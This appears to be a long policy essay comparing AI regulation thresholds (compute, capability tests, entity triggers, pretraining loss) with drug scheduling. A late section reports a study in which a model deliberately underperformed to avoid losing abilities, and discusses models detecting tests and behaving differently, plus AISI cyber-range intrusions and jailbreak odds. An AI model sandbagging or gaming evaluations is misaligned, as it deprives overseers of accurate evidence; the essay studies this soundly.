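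Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, close to the figures Meta published for the largest version of Llama 3.1 in 2024, would take about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations. That is more than three times the EU threshold but only 36% of California's. The developer would have to train the model on about 42 trillion tokens to reach California's threshold of 10^26.

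The formula covers pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use post-training to teach the model to solve problems and act as an assistant. Much of this is reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever worked. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) report industry estimates that post-training takes 10 to 20% of a model's total training compute, and say many observers expect the share to grow.

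Post-training's share of total compute can determine whether a model exceeds a legal threshold. Suppose pretraining takes 9 × 10^25 operations. If post-training makes up 10% of the total, the model uses exactly 10^26 operations, which meets California's threshold but does not exceed it, so SB 53 does not apply. If post-training makes up 20%, the total is about 1.1 × 10^26, and SB 53 applies.

Developers also need to know which compute to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include compute used to generate artificial training data, or compute used in a run that failed and had to restart from an earlier point. The EU Act's recitals count the compute used to generate artificial data. SB 53's definition includes the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, but doesn't mention artificial data. A developer near a threshold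 could therefore get different totals for the same model under the two laws. Ball and Ramakrishnan think these questions have too many possible answers, and expect some companies to choose the ones that keep their models just below the threshold.

### Why lawmakers chose compute

Developers have to reserve chips and set a budget before training a model, so they know roughly how much compute it will take and whether that will exceed a legal threshold. A test of the finished model comes later, when a thief could already steal the weights.

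The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, added by SB 53, requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year and aim for ones that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. Definitions based on compute meet all three criteria fairly well.

*Regulating the AI Frontier*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, makes much the same case. It adds that, for a given type of model, compute correlates strongly with capability, and that the largest training runs cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, so a high compute threshold automatically exempts small developers. Caputo (2025) describes how regulators could watch which companies were gathering chips for a large run and estimate the resulting model's abilities from "scaling laws", the regular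 relationships researchers have found between a run's compute and the model's performance.

The closest thing in drug law is probably the control of precursors, the chemicals used to make drugs. No source draws this parallel, which rests on both being inputs. Officials who see a large purchase of a precursor learn that someone may be about to make a drug and have time to ask questions, but they don't learn how strong the drug will be.

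How accurate a proxy needs to be also depends on what it is used to decide. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), presents SB 53 as a way of generating evidence about AI risks for later policy. If the proxy mostly determines who has to publish documents, a developer covered by mistake loses some staff time. A mistake would do far more harm if the same proxy determined who needed a licence, much as wrongly placing a drug in Schedule I deprives patients of a medicine.

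### What compute misses

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations. Some of these models had advanced the frontier. Kaplan added that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute had typically been too high.

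*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a pseudonymous LessWrong post, quotes Kaplan as adding that "in many cases they used considerably less". According to backslashN, Anthropic later clarified that the figures include post-training. A commenter on the post, Vladimir Nesov, noted that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26.

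If Nesov is right, Anthropic is still a frontier developer under SB 53, because a developer needs only one model above the compute threshold to qualify. But SB 53 requires transparency reports only for frontier models, so most of the 2026 Claude models would not need one. The EU's threshold is a tenth as high and probably still covers most of them.

Anthropic's models had been under the American threshold of 10^26 operations for some time. According to a note that Willison (2025) published, the company told a writer in early 2025 that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. It also said that future models would be much bigger. They may have been, but most of those released in 2026 still did not reach 10^26.

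One reason is that developers keep finding more efficient ways to train. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress as a fall in the compute needed for a given level of capability. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the gain at about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^25 in about 15 months, and a fixed line will say less about danger every year. (Both the EU and California have procedures for revising their lines.)

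Post-training weakens the link further. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories pace themselves with limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before post-training. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a staff member of the evaluation group METR who considers loss a much better measure than compute alone because it reflects gains in efficiency.

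Pretraining loss doesn't measure most of what post-training adds. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures Kaplan used to argue this. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all have a pretraining loss of about 0.90, but they score 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, about 0.876, but scores only 137. A rule that stopped models whose loss fell below a set level would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

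Compute thresholds do a little better here because they generally count post-training, but only by the amount of compute it uses. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a growing share of developers' progress to come from reinforcement learning that uses much less compute than pretraining. A small addition to total compute could then bring a large gain in capability.

Compute that a model uses after training doesn't count toward a training-compute threshold. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier California bill with a threshold of 10^26 operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that OpenAI released o1 at about the same time. The model reasons at length before it answers, and it does better on many tasks when it has more time. A smaller version, o1-mini, almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold but could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Other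 leading developers soon copied the method.

The amount of compute used at run time is a little like the dose of a drug. A threshold on training can't account for it, because users and developers choose it after training, and they can also run hundreds of copies of a small model together. Such use is growing fast. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

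Some of these problems suggest lowering the line, and others suggest raising it. Kaplan's disclosure suggests that 10^26 is too high to catch every frontier model. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, thinks 10^25 is too low. He attacked a draft federal bill with a 10^25 line in a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He said Anthropic had written the bill and predicted that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. For comparison, he put leading models at roughly 10^27, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

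That figure is hard to reconcile with Kaplan's, at least for Anthropic. A threshold of 10^27 would have missed most of the Claude models of 2026, which used less than a tenth of that much training compute. Sacks's worry about start-ups is still reasonable, because a threshold of 10^25 will cover more companies each year as training runs get cheaper. Probably no single threshold can now cover the frontier models and exclude the rest.

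Compute may also become harder to verify. Officials can monitor training runs while they are enormous and few companies can afford them. backslashN raises the concern that if frontier models need less compute than people thought, unmonitored clusters may soon be enough to train dangerous ones, which would undermine international agreements that rely on counting chips.

Compute still has some value as a proxy. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and a company that has trained even one model above 10^26 operations is very probably worth a regulator's attention. Compute seems more useful for identifying such companies than for deciding which of their models are dangerous.

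### Executive Order 14409

A government can test directly for the capability it fears instead of using a proxy. On 2 June 2026, President Trump ordered such tests for hacking ability in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Section 3 gave officials 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process that would assess AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the threshold for calling a model a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes the designation after consulting other officials.

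The order also told officials to design a voluntary framework for developers. Under it, developers can ask the government whether a model under development meets the designation. They can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners". They can also work with the government to choose those partners, who get early access so they can strengthen critical infrastructure. The public may have to wait longer, because the 30 days cover only the period before the release to partners.

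The order says that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Designation alone therefore does not require a developer to do anything. By contrast, a drug becomes subject to a package of controls and criminal penalties as soon as its scheduling takes effect.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order does not define a covered frontier model. It expects gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks. It also notes that the administration separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, published in August 2026 by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation,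 goes further and says the administration was regularly preventing releases "based on unspecified criteria". If so, the disclaimer accurately describes the order but not what the government does in practice.

The order's trigger is a direct test of hacking ability, whereas compute is only an indirect indicator of it. A small, efficient model that could hack into a bank would qualify, and a huge model that was poor at hacking would not. But the test covers no other danger, so a model that could help design a pathogen would not be designated if its cyber skills were ordinary.

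Keeping the benchmark secret makes the test harder to game, and publishing the tasks might teach attackers something. But a developer can't tell from the published text whether its model is covered, and has to ask. The order does badly on California's criteria for a good definition, because nobody can apply it before training and no outsider can verify the result. The DEA, by contrast, normally publishes its reasons for scheduling a drug, and a manufacturer can contest them.

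### Thresholds that developers set for themselves

AI companies adopted capability triggers before governments did. In a safety framework, a company names dangerous capabilities in advance and says what it will do if a model reaches them. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explains that these frameworks connect test results to decisions about development and deployment. Anthropic's framework is the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework. The companies revise these documents from time to time, and the table gives examples from the 2025 versions.

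| Company | Threshold for weapons | Threshold for AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Fully automates the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic |
| OpenAI ("High" level) | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats | Is as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant |
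| Google DeepMind | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add severe expected harm | Speeds up AI progress substantially, for example to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024 |

These thresholds describe what a model would let someone do, which is closer to what lawmakers care about than a count of operations. They are also vaguer, because two honest evaluators could disagree about whether help is "significant" or "meaningful", and it is unclear whether any test could settle the question. The CSA's standard of "high potential for abuse" is no more precise.

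SB 53 brings these private thresholds into law by requiring each large frontier developer to publish a framework explaining how it defines and assesses the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. The statute covers companies based on compute and revenue, but lets each company choose its own capability triggers. The equivalent in drug law would be to let each manufacturer write its own schedules, as long as it published them.

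Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if a law applies only once a dangerous capability is found, developers have a reason not to look for one. The public currently relies on developers for much of what it knows about the risks. A regulator could require the tests or run them itself. Executive Order 14409 has the government do the testing, but a developer can still withhold its model from the NSA. Ball and Ramakrishnan also point out that dangerous properties may emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure.

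The ability to do AI research now attracts more attention than any other capability. In November 2026 Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which covers expected as well as observed speed-ups. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had estimated a few days earlier that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

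Politicians have started to propose rules for recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announces recommendations that would let the state cap the development and use of this capability. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan has added a category of catastrophic risk from self-improvement to the proposed FRONTIER Act in Congress.

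Such rules are hard to apply to a model alone, because how much it speeds up research depends on the company's chips, staff and methods. METR had to study Anthropic as a whole to estimate this speedup. The same model might not speed up research at all in a university department.

### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample text for an entity trigger covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion developing broadly capable AI models in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration, and say that lawmakers could count only spending on compute instead of all research spending.

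Their main argument for such a trigger is that many of the risks don't come from any one model, so a rule about individual models would miss them. A foreign government might steal a company's poorly guarded training method and use it to build powerful models. An employee might sabotage the systems that monitor for danger. Or a company might own one model that acts skilfully on its own and a weaker one that contains non-public information about biological threats, and the two together could be more dangerous than either alone.

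They also argue that companies change more slowly than models. They count only five to ten US firms at the frontier. A legislator with no technical background can follow a company's spending more easily than its training methods. A high threshold would exempt start-ups and let regulators concentrate their few experts where the risks are greatest.

Recent spending supports part of this. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on computing power and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026. Some of that went to serving customers and would not count as research, but the company's research spending is very unlikely to be below $1 billion a year. The sample trigger would therefore easily cover Anthropic, while California's compute threshold misses most of Anthropic's recent models. But Anthropic spent only $433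 million on compute in 2023, so the sample trigger might well have missed it then, even though it was already building some of the world's leading models.

Ball and Ramakrishnan think frontier AI is more like banking than like pharmaceuticals. American law regulates drugs product by product, they write, because drug development is slow and a firm usually can't make a medicine riskier once it has shipped. But a failure in a bank's processes can turn a safe product into a dangerous one overnight, and US law regulates many financial institutions as entities.

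The contrast is less sharp than they suggest. The oxycodone molecule didn't change during the 1990s, but Purdue's marketing changed who took it and how much harm it did. The CSA's registration rules also apply to entities, whatever their size, so a village pharmacy that stocks oxycodone must register just as a multinational must.

A size threshold is also the weakest point of an entity trigger, because it assumes that only rich companies can build dangerous models. That assumption was reasonable when each gain in capability took a much larger training run, but it is less safe if efficiency improves sixfold a year, or if a small firm can copy much of a stronger model's ability by training on its outputs. According to the law firm ZwillGen, SB 53 acknowledges that smaller systems may pose risks in the future and suggests that further legislation may be needed to address them.

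California's legislators chose a financial threshold based on revenue, which they raised from $100 million to $500 million while the bill was in progress, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but nothing to sell could therefore train a model using more than 10^26 operations and still avoid the strictest duties. A threshold based on research spending, as Ball and Ramakrishnan propose, would cover that laboratory. However, it would be harder for outsiders to check, because companies have some freedom in what they call research and can divide the spending among affiliates.

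An entity trigger also does not settle which of a covered company's models need the most care. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that some duties inside such a regime would still depend on a model's properties, so regulators would still need capability tests. Under an entity trigger, though, a disputed or mistaken test result would change what a company had to do about one model but would not take the company outside the law.

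## Measuring inherent danger: abuse potential and model capability

Since before the CSA, drug officials have had to judge how dangerous substances are. They can draw on laboratory tests, animal experiments, trials with volunteers and surveys of the public, but they still disagree about how to interpret the evidence.

### How scientists assess abuse potential

Pharmacologists usually start with receptors, the proteins on nerve cells that drugs attach to. They check whether a new substance attaches to the same receptors as a known drug of abuse, and whether it activates them. Morphine and naloxone, the medicine that reverses opioid overdoses, attach to the same receptor, but morphine activates it and naloxone blocks it.

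Animal experiments show whether a drug is rewarding. In a self-administration study, a rat or monkey can press a lever to get a small dose through a tube in a vein. If it presses much more for the drug than for salt water, researchers can raise the number of presses required for each dose until the animal gives up, and compare that limit across drugs. In a simpler test, conditioned place preference, they give an animal the drug in one chamber and salt water in another, and later see which chamber it spends more time in.

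In human studies, researchers recruit people who already take drugs recreationally. On separate days, each volunteer takes a placebo, a familiar drug and several doses of the new one, and neither the volunteers nor the staff know which is which. The volunteers rate how much they like the effect, often on a scale from 0 to 100 where 50 means they neither like nor dislike it. Once a drug is in wide use, officials can also use data from surveys, hospital records, calls to poison centres and death certificates.

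The DEA's *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2026), the order that moved medical marijuana to Schedule III, summarises a 2023 evaluation of the drug by the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which normally advises the DEA on the science before a drug changes schedule. THC activates the CB1 cannabinoid receptor. Animals will self-administer it and prefer the place where they received it. People in experiments report euphoria, and sometimes anxiety. In a 2022 national survey, half of nonmedical users took marijuana on fewer than five days a month, and 30% on 20 days or more.

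These kinds of evidence don't always agree. Animals do not reliably self-administer LSD, which is in Schedule I, but they do self-administer nicotine, which the CSA does not control in tobacco. The animal and volunteer studies also mostly measure whether someone will want a drug again, not how much it will harm them.

Dose and route change the results too. Chewing coca leaves and smoking crack both deliver cocaine, but smoking crack delivers far more of it to the brain, and far faster. Even addiction depends partly on setting. The sociologist Lee Robins studied US soldiers who returned from Vietnam in the early 1970s. About a fifth of enlisted men had become addicted to heroin or other opiates there, but only about one in twenty of those became addicted again in their first year home, where heroin cost more and they were no longer at war.

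### Counting users

The CSA does not explain how to turn this evidence into a level of abuse potential. The legal scholar Kreit (2026), in *How Marijuana Rescheduling Could Transform the Controlled Substances Act*, traces the DEA's approach to a regulation written for an older statute, the Drug Abuse Control Amendments of 1965. Under it, officials could find that a drug had a potential for abuse on any of four grounds:

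1. people take it in amounts that endanger themselves or others;
2. significant amounts leave legitimate channels;
3. people take it on their own initiative and not on medical advice;
4. it is a new drug that acts much like one already on the list.

Under the 1965 law, officials only had to decide whether a drug had a potential for abuse. The CSA also requires them to rank drugs against each other, and the four grounds gave little help with that. Five years after the CSA passed, a former DEA lawyer pointed out that neither the statute nor its history settled whether physical harm is worse than psychological harm, or whether a truck driver's misuse of stimulants is less serious than a teenager's. Kreit writes that the DEA has never tried to answer such questions. In 1987, a federal appeals court acknowledged that the DEA's rule on MDMA (ecstasy) gave no legal standard for a "high" potential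 for abuse, but upheld the finding because MDMA closely resembled drugs already found to have a high potential.

Without a standard, the DEA could emphasise whatever figure it liked, and for marijuana it emphasised the number of users. In 2016 it followed HHS's advice at the time and refused to reschedule the drug, because many people used it regularly and a vast amount was available illegally. It also cited 455,668 emergency department visits involving marijuana in 2011, compared with 258,482 involving heroin.

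The reasoning Kreit describes is close to circular. Doctors cannot prescribe a Schedule I drug, so almost everyone who takes one does so on their own initiative, and their use then counts as evidence that the drug belongs in Schedule I. On this approach, a mild drug looks more dangerous as it becomes more popular, even if nobody comes to harm.

In 2023, HHS used much the same four grounds but divided the number of bad outcomes by the number of people who had used each drug in the past year.

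| Outcome | Heroin | Cocaine | Marijuana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency department visits per 100,000 users | 46,281 | 7,119 | 1,529 |
| Hospitalisations per 100,000 users | 757 | 145 | 11 |
| Poison-centre cases per million users | 7,201 | 389 | 70 |
| Users who met at least two of 11 criteria for a substance use disorder | 81% | 30% | 30% |

Marijuana was linked to more emergency visits than heroin, but heroin's rate per user was about 30 times higher. Alcohol's rate was 1,715, slightly above marijuana's.

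Dividing by the number of users is a clear improvement, but the resulting rates still reflect more than the drug itself. Someone who took a drug once in the year counts the same as someone who took it daily. Heroin's rates also reflect the illegal market, where buyers can't tell how strong a dose is or whether it contains fentanyl. And the ranking depends on which outcome is measured. Marijuana looks far safer than cocaine in hospital records but no better on substance use disorders.

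HHS only partly followed its own figures when it recommended Schedule III for marijuana. Benzodiazepines, the sedatives that include Valium, are in the less restrictive Schedule IV, yet they had higher rates than marijuana of both hospitalisation (73) and poison-centre cases (139). HHS observed that rankings of harm often do not match the schedules. Kreit suspects that marijuana's popularity still counted against it.

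The EU AI Act could cause a similar confusion, because Annex XIII includes a model's number of business users among its criteria for systemic risk. The number of users measures exposure, or how many people a fault would affect. Expected harm is roughly exposure multiplied by the risk per user. Suppose one model has 20,000 business customers, each with a one-in-a-million chance of causing a serious incident in a year, and another has 50 customers, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance. The popular model would cause an expected 0.02 incidents a year, and the less popular one 0.05.

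Exposure is still a fair reason to inspect a popular model first, since a small fault could do a lot of damage. But officials who record exposure as a sign of dangerous capability will repeat the DEA's mistake and overlook a dangerous model that has no customers yet.

### Ranking drugs by expert judgement

Nutt, King and Phillips (2010), in *Drug harms in the UK*, tried to weigh the harms of drugs openly. Their article appeared in *The Lancet* a year after the British government dismissed David Nutt, a psychopharmacologist, as its chief drugs adviser. Members of a committee that Nutt had founded and two invited specialists met for a day and scored 20 drugs on 16 criteria. Nine criteria covered harm to the user, such as death, dependence and damage to mental health, and the other seven covered harm to others, such as injury, crime and economic cost.

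On each criterion the most harmful drug scored 100, and a drug the panel thought half as harmful scored 50. The panel then weighted the criteria by asking how much the gap between the worst drug and no harm at all mattered on one criterion compared with another. A drug's total is the weighted sum of its scores:

overall harm = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₁₆s₁₆

Here s is the drug's score on a criterion, w is that criterion's weight, and the weights add up to 1. A drug that scored 100 on a criterion with a weight of 0.1 would gain 10 points in its overall score.

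| Drug | Overall harm | UK legal class in 2010 (A is strictest) |
|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | 72 | None |
| Heroin | 55 | A |
| Crack cocaine | 54 | A |
| Tobacco | 26 | None |
| Cannabis | 20 | B |
| Ecstasy | 9 | A |
| LSD | 7 | A |

The scores had almost no relation to the legal classes, with a correlation of 0.04. Newspapers mostly reported that alcohol was worse than heroin. Alcohol did score higher overall, 72 points to 55, but 46 of its points came from harm to others, compared with 21 of heroin's. On harm to the user alone, crack, heroin and methamphetamine all scored higher than alcohol.

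Much of the published criticism concerned what the total score measured. Most British adults drink and very few take heroin, so a score that includes national economic cost partly measures how common a drug is. Rolles and Measham (2011), in *Questioning the method and utility of ranking drug harms in drug policy*, objected that the panel had not separated the harm a drug causes from the harm that comes from its legal status. They also objected to giving one score to a substance that people take in different strengths, by different routes and in different settings. Caulkins, Reuter and Coulson (2011), in *Basing drug scheduling decisions on scientific ranking of harmfulness*, doubted that any single ranking could determine which drugs a government should ban.

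Nutt and colleagues accepted that availability and legal status affect many harms, and that their results might not apply in countries with different laws. They also reported that only large changes in the weights altered the ranking much. This offers some reassurance about the weights, but not about the scores, which came from one small panel. Critics can at least see the panel's weights and change them. The DEA publishes no weights, and has called abuse potential a complex determination that no single test can settle.

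### Testing a model for a dangerous capability

Evaluators of AI models rely mainly on benchmarks, expert red-teaming, uplift studies and simulated environments. They have no universally accepted equivalent of a receptor test.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with answers that a computer can check. It costs little to run and is repeatable, but it can't distinguish between models that get everything right. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post, the model scored only 39% when OpenAI used a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The newer flaws may be harder to exploit, or the model may have seen discussions of the older ones in training. Either way, a regulator who had set a threshold on the old benchmark could no longer use it to tell the strongest models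 apart.

In expert red-teaming, specialists spend days or weeks trying to get a model to do something harmful. They can follow leads that a fixed list of tasks would not include. But the result depends on who they are and how long they have, and another team may not be able to repeat it.

An uplift study measures how much a model helps people do a task. In early 2024, OpenAI gave 50 biology experts and 50 students tasks related to making a biological threat. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use GPT-4. GPT-4 raised the experts' average accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. GPT-4 is long out of date, but the study's design is still the closest match to the weapons thresholds in companies' safety frameworks. However, uplift studies are slow and expensive, and their results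 depend on what the comparison group can use. If everyone already has a good chatbot, a slightly better one will show little uplift, even if both would have alarmed evaluators a few years earlier.

Evaluators use simulated networks, or cyber ranges, to test whether a model can carry out a whole attack by itself. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, used to rely on hacking puzzles from public competitions. Ghanem (2025) explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that these puzzles were too simple and unrealistic, and seldom included the monitoring that real defenders use. AISI therefore began to build its own networks.

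### AISI's hardest cyber range

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one of these networks, a small and weakly defended one called The Last Ones. AISI said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system, because the network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. It also warned that undefended ranges would soon be too easy to show differences between the best models.

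AISI then spent five months on a harder range, Zero Energy, which represents a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. Zorz (2026) describes its design in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the security architecture. The network has separate sets of Windows accounts and machines for corporate, management and research work. Its protections include encrypted or signed internal traffic, software that monitors each machine for malicious activity, and a dedicated workstation for administrators. Unlike earlier ranges, it has no deliberately planted way in.

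Each model started on an ordinary attacker's computer with a connection to the network but no passwords for it. AISI told the model only its objective, which was to obtain the scrambled password of the main administrator account in the research section.

| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
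| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | Not applicable | Not applicable |

Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the range to remain unbeaten for much longer. The two successful models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, tested them with experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this in its earlier ranges.

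Several features of the test made it easier than a real attack. AISI misconfigured the network's router, which let the models fake connections that seemed to come from inside and reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. Automatic protection was running, but no person or AI system was watching for intruders or responding to them. AISI had also turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords because it did not work well in the simulation. The network was small, with no cloud services, no real users and none of the old equipment that most companies have.

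The setup error alone does not explain the result, because GPT-5.6 Sol had the same advantage and still failed. The comparison between the three models is therefore sounder than any claim about a particular bank or hospital. The result suggests that the two newer models can break into a small, hardened network that nobody is guarding. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) calls this a rapid advance since April, which seems right.

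### Budget, tools and safeguards

A score on such a test depends on the test setup as well as the model. If AISI had stopped every run after five hours, it would have recorded no successes for GPT-6.2 Astra and reported the range as unbeaten, even though the model would have been just as capable. Zorz notes that better supporting software, a larger budget or a human steering the model could all improve on AISI's results. AISI also did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. An alert security team would make the models' results worse.

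Budget therefore works much like dose, and the presence or absence of defenders much like setting. A toxicology report that a chemical is safe isn't useful if it doesn't state how much the subjects took. The same seems true of a report that a model cannot hack a hardened network if it doesn't state the budget, the tools and the state of the defences.

Two evaluators who test the same model can also reach different conclusions. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the outside testing company Irregular found that the model averaged 100% on single challenges in network attack and in finding and exploiting flaws, but only 52% on evasion, hardly better than GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. Irregular concluded that the model could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, whereas AISI saw it beat a hardened network in every completed run. The two probably mean different things by "hardened", and the router error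 may account for some of the difference.

That word also matters in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, under which OpenAI rates a model's cyber capability as "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. Zero Energy resembles the second condition fairly closely, and AISI said its results supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models met the threshold. But the framework gives no number for "many" and no test for "hardened".

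Evaluators also have to decide whether to test a model with its safeguards on. AISI tested with them off, so its figures do not show what the public could do with the product. OpenAI says that in its own tests with safeguards on, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But attackers can try repeatedly, and if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made 20 would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky, so the true figure could be much lower.

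Testing a model with safeguards and testing it without them inform different decisions. Results without safeguards matter if the weights are stolen or released for anyone to download, since a user can often remove the safeguards from a copy. Results with safeguards matter for a product that stays on the developer's servers. Drug officials faced a similar problem in 2010, when Purdue made OxyContin tablets harder to crush for snorting or injecting. Oxycodone stayed in Schedule II because the DEA was classifying the drug rather than the tablet.

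### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a drug, a model can sometimes detect that it is being tested and behave differently, which could affect the results of a capability test. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, Meinke, Schoen and colleagues (2024) gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiplication problems and let it come across a document stating that a high score would lead its developers to remove some of its abilities. Its accuracy fell from 99% to 34%. The model was not told to do badly, although its instructions encouraged it to pursue another goal.

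When a model breaks into a network in one of AISI's tests, that is good evidence of capability even if it suspected it was being tested, because it can't fake a successful break-in. A failure is harder to interpret, since the model could be either unable to break in or concealing its ability. This matters most for a capability trigger that exempts models that fail a test. Evaluators can reduce the doubt by training the model further on the task, which tends to bring out abilities it was holding back, or by examining its internal activity.

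Tests of behaviour have a harder problem, which is that a model may act differently when it can tell it is being tested. Good conduct in an obvious test is therefore little evidence that a model wouldn't sabotage its developer's monitoring elsewhere. Developers can make tests look more like ordinary work, but models are getting better at spotting the difference.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

The difficulty of testing finished models helps to explain the appeal of a measure that developers can take earlier. Pretraining loss, the yardstick that Pachocki proposed, is the average surprise of a model at each token of a text it has not seen:

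loss = −(1/N) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N]

Here N is the number of tokens and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. If a model gives the right tokens of a three-token text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5, its loss is about 0.92 and its perplexity about 2.5. Its uncertainty at each token is roughly that of a choice among two and a half equally likely tokens.

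Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most of a modern model's intelligence comes from learning to predict text, and that other techniques mostly make use of it. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI measures loss on internal code that it keeps out of training. This loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. Perplexity fell from 2.7 to 2.1 between those points, which looks small for such a large change in ability. OpenAI's chief scientist proposes that laboratories not pass an agreed limit until their ability to monitor AI behaviour has reached a set milestone.

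OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman took up the idea on 30 November. They reportedly want laboratories to agree on limits and put safeguards in place before each increase in capability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Altman said the limits could rise "as confidence in safety measures increases and as human capabilities grow" (quoted in Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*).

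Kaplan replied for Anthropic four days later, publishing the company's loss figures and offering to work on shared measures. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but saw problems with using it as a limit. One problem is that each company measures loss on its own code. A company with tidy, repetitive code would record a lower loss than a rival with the same model and messier code, so the same limit would restrict them differently. A public test text would fix this, but developers could train on it. An outside evaluator who kept a shared text secret might avoid both problems, and The Rupture Brief reports that Kaplan's post, unlike OpenAI's two essays, raises the possibility of evaluators inside the laboratories.

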